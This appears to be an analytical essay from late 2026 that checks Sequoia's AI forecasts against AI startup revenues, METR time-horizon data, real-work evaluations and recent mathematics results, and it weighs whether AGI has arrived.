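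In medicine Cahn was right. About two-thirds of American doctors now use OpenEvidence, according to Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*. In its own announcement, OpenEvidence (2026) reported that doctors in an independent study by Stanford and Harvard researchers had chosen it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. Its latest funding round valued it at $15 billion, a quarter more than in January, according to DoNews' *OpenEvidence获2.5亿美元融资，估值达150亿美元* (2026). Advertisers fund the service and doctors use it free, so heavy use is weaker evidence of what doctors would pay for. Stenlund also reports growing doubts about whether it is reliable enough to guide treatment, which its wide use doesn't resolve.

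Harvey does charge, and by September 2026 it had passed $400 million of annual recurring revenue from more than 3,000 customers, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). That is roughly $130,000 per customer. It's less obvious that Harvey is still a search engine. *Harvey's strategic evolution* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession) describes Harvey becoming a platform and infrastructure for legal work, and *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also bought Guardrails AI, whose software checks the output of language models. Law has its own AI products, as Cahn expected, but lawyers are paying for much more than answers to questions.

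### Coding was the bigger product

Cahn defined "search" very broadly. He described Midjourney, an image generator, as search over the "pixelverse", and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, as search over the "codeverse". Almost any AI product that succeeded in 2025 would have counted in his favour under this definition, but it also led him to underrate the most successful one.

A search engine finds information and leaves the user to act on it. By 2025, coding tools were writing programs, running them and fixing the errors. That is much closer to doing the job, and employers will pay more for it. Cahn predicted that programmers would want AI inside the editor they already used, and Cursor's success supports this. But he mentioned coding tools only briefly, in a section about search.

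His colleagues were quicker to recognize coding. At a Sequoia event on 2 May 2025, five months after the essay, Sonya Huang said that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025). Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public that month and said in December that the product's run-rate revenue had reached $1 billion. By then Cahn had changed his mind too. "A Tale of Two AIs" dropped AI search from his list of killer apps and named two, coding and ChatGPT. He expected each to approach or pass $10 billion in revenue.

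Company valuations show much the same pattern, with coding ahead of professional search. Investors valued Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, at $48 billion in September 2026 (Riley, 2026, *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*). Adding the $60 billion that SpaceX paid for Cursor brings the total for the two coding companies to $108 billion. Harvey and OpenEvidence, Cahn's two best examples of professional search, are worth about $31 billion together. Valuations are guesses about the future, but coding also leads in revenue.

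### The "$0 to $1B" club

Cahn predicted that in 2026 people would begin to talk about a "$0 to $1B" club, after the "$0 to $100M" club of fast-growing startups in 2025. He must have meant yearly revenue, which startups nearly always report as a run rate.

The table leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which passed $1 billion long ago. Mercor's figure comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Cognition (2026) announced its own figure, and the ElevenLabs figure comes from *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026). The figures for Lovable and Replit are outside estimates from Sacra's *Lovable* and *Replit passes $500M/year* (2026).

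| Startup | What it sells | Run-rate revenue | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Code editor | Over $1 billion | November 2025 | SiliconANGLE |
| Mercor | Training data and model testing by human experts | $2 billion | June 2026 | 茄子 |
| Cognition | Coding agent | $1 billion | September 2026 | Cognition |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | $600 million | July 2026 | Dina |
| Lovable | Apps built from a plain-language description | $600 million | September 2026 | Sacra |
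| Replit | Apps built from a plain-language description | $525 million | April 2026 | Sacra |
| Harvey | Legal work | Over $400 million | September 2026 | Ambrogi |

The club exists, but Cursor had joined it a month before Cahn predicted it. By the following August, Cursor was a subsidiary of SpaceX. Cognition took 32 months from its founding to join, with some help from buying Windsurf, a rival code editor, in 2025. DeepSeek may also belong. DoNews carried an item in September 2026 putting its run rate above $1 billion, but that is thin evidence.

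Mercor is an awkward fit for the club. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the lawyers, doctors and other experts who do the work, so it keeps only about $660 million of its $2 billion. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. Cahn presented the club as a sign that ordinary customers were adopting AI, but Mercor's growth mostly reflects how much AI laboratories spend on training. Without Mercor, the club has two clear members, and both sell tools for writing software. Cahn expected startups to succeed in many niches, and they have, but at about half the size he expected.

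His claim that the best startups earn more than $1 million per employee now looks modest. Lovable had 146 staff when it reported $500 million of run-rate revenue (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*), which is about $3.4 million per employee.

### Buying AI and building it

Cahn also expected companies and consumers to keep adopting AI, whatever happened to the hype. Surveys usually ask whether an organisation uses AI at all, which is a poor test because most already do. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) found that 88% of respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier, so the figure could hardly rise much in 2026. Only about a third had begun to extend AI across the whole organisation, which left more room for growth there. Company spending is a better test, and the growth at Anthropic, Harvey and OpenAI's enterprise business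 leaves little doubt that Cahn was right about adoption.

It is less certain that he was right about large companies building their own AI. At the end of 2025, he stated as fact that they were struggling to do so, and he expected disappointed companies to turn to startups. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic, published a survey that December that fits this view. Companies were buying about 76% of their AI applications and building the rest, whereas in 2024 the split was almost even.

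Coding agents may since have made building easier. A bank whose engineers use Devin or Claude Code can write internal tools it once would have had to buy. The agent's seller earns revenue either way, so strong sales at Cognition don't show whether the bank built or bought. Mercor expects more building. It told investors that by 2028 AI startups and large companies would bring in more of its revenue than the model developers, partly by paying it to test models they had adapted for themselves. Citi is already a customer. In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation to take its agent testing to large companies (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Its investors are betting that many companies will want their own AI and need help testing whether it works.

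## Did AGI arrive in 2026, or slip to the 2030s?

Cahn expected customers to keep buying AI in 2026 even though he thought AGI would be delayed. In "A Tale of Two AIs", he wrote that people in Silicon Valley used to talk freely of "AGI in 2027" but had been backing away from that date since June 2025. His evidence was three interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success); Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away, and Sutskever gave five to twenty years for a machine that learns as well as a person does. "The 2030s, at earliest" was a fair reading of these interviews.

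Cahn predicted that AGI would not arrive until the 2030s and that this view would become popular outside Silicon Valley during 2026. Only the second prediction can be checked now. His main worry was that the data centres under construction would be out of date by the time AGI arrived.

Much of the disagreement with Grady and Huang, who announced weeks later that AGI had arrived, is about definitions. Sutton and Sutskever meant a machine that keeps learning from experience, while Grady and Huang ask only whether the software gets the job done. Grady and Huang also don't expect agents to do a year's work reliably until 2034, so anyone who reserves the term AGI for that ability would read their essay as a forecast for the 2030s, much like Cahn's.

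### "The ability to figure things out"

That is the whole of Grady and Huang's definition, in the essay on Sequoia Capital's website. They call it functional rather than technical. A person who can figure things out has some knowledge, can reason about it, and can keep trying until something works. They match each of these with a stage in the development of AI:

- Knowledge comes from pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. This gave the world ChatGPT in 2022.
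- Reasoning comes from inference-time compute, which means letting the model work on a problem for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1 introduced this in late 2024.
- Iteration comes from long-horizon agents such as Claude Code, the newest of the three.

Their example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with outside programmers. The agent finds little useful information in LinkedIn job titles, so it looks for good conference talks on YouTube, checks the speakers' Twitter accounts and, after 31 minutes, has one candidate and a draft email.

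Grady and Huang admit that agents can go badly wrong, but their story ends before anyone could tell whether this one did. The agent picked the candidate partly because she had been posting less and hadn't updated her LinkedIn page for two months, which might mean that she wanted to leave her job or was busy with it. A coding agent can check its work right away by running the program, but the founder would need weeks to learn whether the candidate was interested and months to learn whether she was any good.

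The definition excludes the ChatGPT of 2022, which couldn't iterate. It is hard to say what else it excludes, since it sets no minimum for the range of subjects, the difficulty of the problems or the rate of success. For example, a chess program has knowledge of the game, reasons about positions and revises its choice as it searches, so the definition excludes it only if the word "things" means more than chess.

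Grady and Huang offer coding agents as the first example of AGI. They have a point, because code is a general tool, and an agent that can write it can also search the web or analyse a company's accounts. But developers can check code automatically, which makes it unusually easy to train a model on. The best model at coding isn't necessarily the best at mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. The gaps are small, but success at coding is probably a weaker guide to how well a model would do a recruiter's work, which is much less like coding than mathematics is.

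### From half an hour to a century

Grady and Huang wrote that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it is the performance of long-horizon agents. The curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without help. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability.

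Grady and Huang assumed that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026 and that this time would double every seven months. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long, which is four doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12 doublings, and a century of working years takes about 6.6 more. The table compares their dates with the dates this arithmetic gives, then repeats the calculation with a more recent doubling time.

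| Length of task | Doublings from 30 minutes | Grady and Huang's date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day (8 hours) | 4 | 2028 | May 2028 | March 2027 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 12 | 2034 | January 2033 | August 2029 |
| A century (200,000 hours) | 18.6 | 2037 | November 2036 | August 2031 |

Sequoia's date of 2034 for a year's work is about a year too late. Counting every hour of the year, including nights, gives 2034, but it also moves the date for a day's work to 2029 and for a century's work to 2038. Sequoia probably rounded generously.

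The doubling time matters much more, and theirs was already out of date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had put it at around 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 historically. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test and removed some flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* put the growth in horizons at tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't come by November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The new tests include much longer tasks, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing The Information. At that pace, agents would be able to do a year's work just before the 2030s.

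It is less clear what would count as a century's work. Grady and Huang suggest cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials, or mining every customer support ticket ever filed. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Thousands of agents could share most of the work on those tickets today, without any further doubling of the time horizon.

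Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, doubts that many tasks are really a year long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she suggests that most big software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80 hours of work could make progress on a project of any size, and AI would reach the last two rows of the table at almost the same time. She thinks it probably isn't entirely true, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

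Grady and Huang also confuse two measures of time. The 31 minutes in their recruiting story is how long the agent took, while METR counts how long a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. A human recruiter could easily spend a day on that search, so by METR's measure the agent's task was much longer than the 30 minutes Grady and Huang thought agents could handle reliably.

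### How reliable is "reliably"?

METR publishes horizons at two success rates, 50% and 80%. It assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of the task's length increases. The two horizons are then related by a formula:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β is the steepness of the fall. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.6 it is about a tenth. When Grady and Huang wrote, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon, at about five hours. Their figure of 30 minutes is close to what the leading models managed at 80%. A model at that level still fails one task in five, too often for an employer to consider it reliable.

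The measurements are rough. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its 80% horizon was little more than an hour. In a March note, METR reanalysed the same results in other reasonable ways. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the 12-hour estimate to just over seven. Fitting other curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and as much as doubled their 80% horizons. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

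Understanding AI reasonably asked whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. The November results make an artifact less likely because they still show rapid growth on a test with longer tasks. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Errors in the level of METR's time horizons affect the dates less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by only about four months. The greater risk is that the doubling won't continue,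 or won't mean the same thing on longer tasks.

METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans as an equal increase in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. They found that difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed fairly steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

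Grady and Huang start from 30 minutes, just above the easy stretch. The relationship is close to a straight line from there to about 30 hours, so the easy stretch doesn't undermine their date for a full day's work. But some of the earlier growth in 80% horizons, which might give a reader confidence in the curve, came easily. Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and they see no reason why the straight line should continue beyond that. A year's work is more than 60 times as long as the longest task they could study.

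On 14 January, the same day as Grady and Huang's essay, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March she thought this forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had been measured at half her median with ten months of the year left, and it could already solve 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. The working week reported in November is at the top of her first range and well short of her second guess, so she may have overcorrected.

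### Judgment and real work

In its November update, METR also tested models on tasks with no answer key, and they did badly. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why progress in coding doesn't carry over easily to choosing a research direction or deciding whom to hire.

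Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best 80% horizon on METR-style tasks had reached 26.7 hours by September, more than three times the full day of work that Grady and Huang expected in 2028. But OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work imply horizons of about 12 and nine minutes, respectively, at the same success rate. Grady and Huang's forecast was therefore far too cautious for benchmarks, but even their 30-minute starting point was too high for research inside these two leading laboratories.

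The comparison is a little unfair. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's general index of ability, not from METR's tests, and the figure describes the best model rather than the ones in OpenAI's and Google's data. Comparing the same models reduces the gap from more than a hundredfold to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks, it would be only about 18 months behind. Naam finds much slower improvement on real work at OpenAI, though from just four months of data.

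Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to rely on their first attempt, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

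Grady and Huang call this software AGI because it can iterate, so its reliance on a first attempt weakens their case. Epoch is one small organisation with high standards, and plenty of human applicants would presumably fail its test too. Even so, if AGI has to cover most intellectual work, these results are strong evidence that it didn't arrive in January 2026, or by November.

### Mathematics changes some minds

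In mathematics, the models are now well beyond most experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model also disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

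This is better evidence for Grady and Huang's view than anything in their essay. A model can't solve an open problem by remembering the answer, and it has to abandon many bad ideas along the way. But mathematicians can check a proof, so these results don't show that AI can handle work where success is a matter of opinion.

They were enough to change the mind of Patel, whose interviews Cahn had relied on. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

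AI researchers matter most in this forecast because their work is to improve AI. If models can take over that work, progress could speed up, and even a 3.6-month doubling time would underestimate the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found signs that this has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration continued.

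Outsiders can't examine the case properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sequoia now has a large stake in Anthropic to protect. The researchers who saw the evidence were quite unsure how to interpret it. A fortnight later, METR tested the ability to choose a good research direction, which a self-improving AI would need, and found it weak.

Cahn wrongly predicted that belief in a later AGI would spread during 2026. By November, the interviewer he had cited for that view was forecasting expert-level AI in every field by 2030. The later date is still a respectable position. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040.
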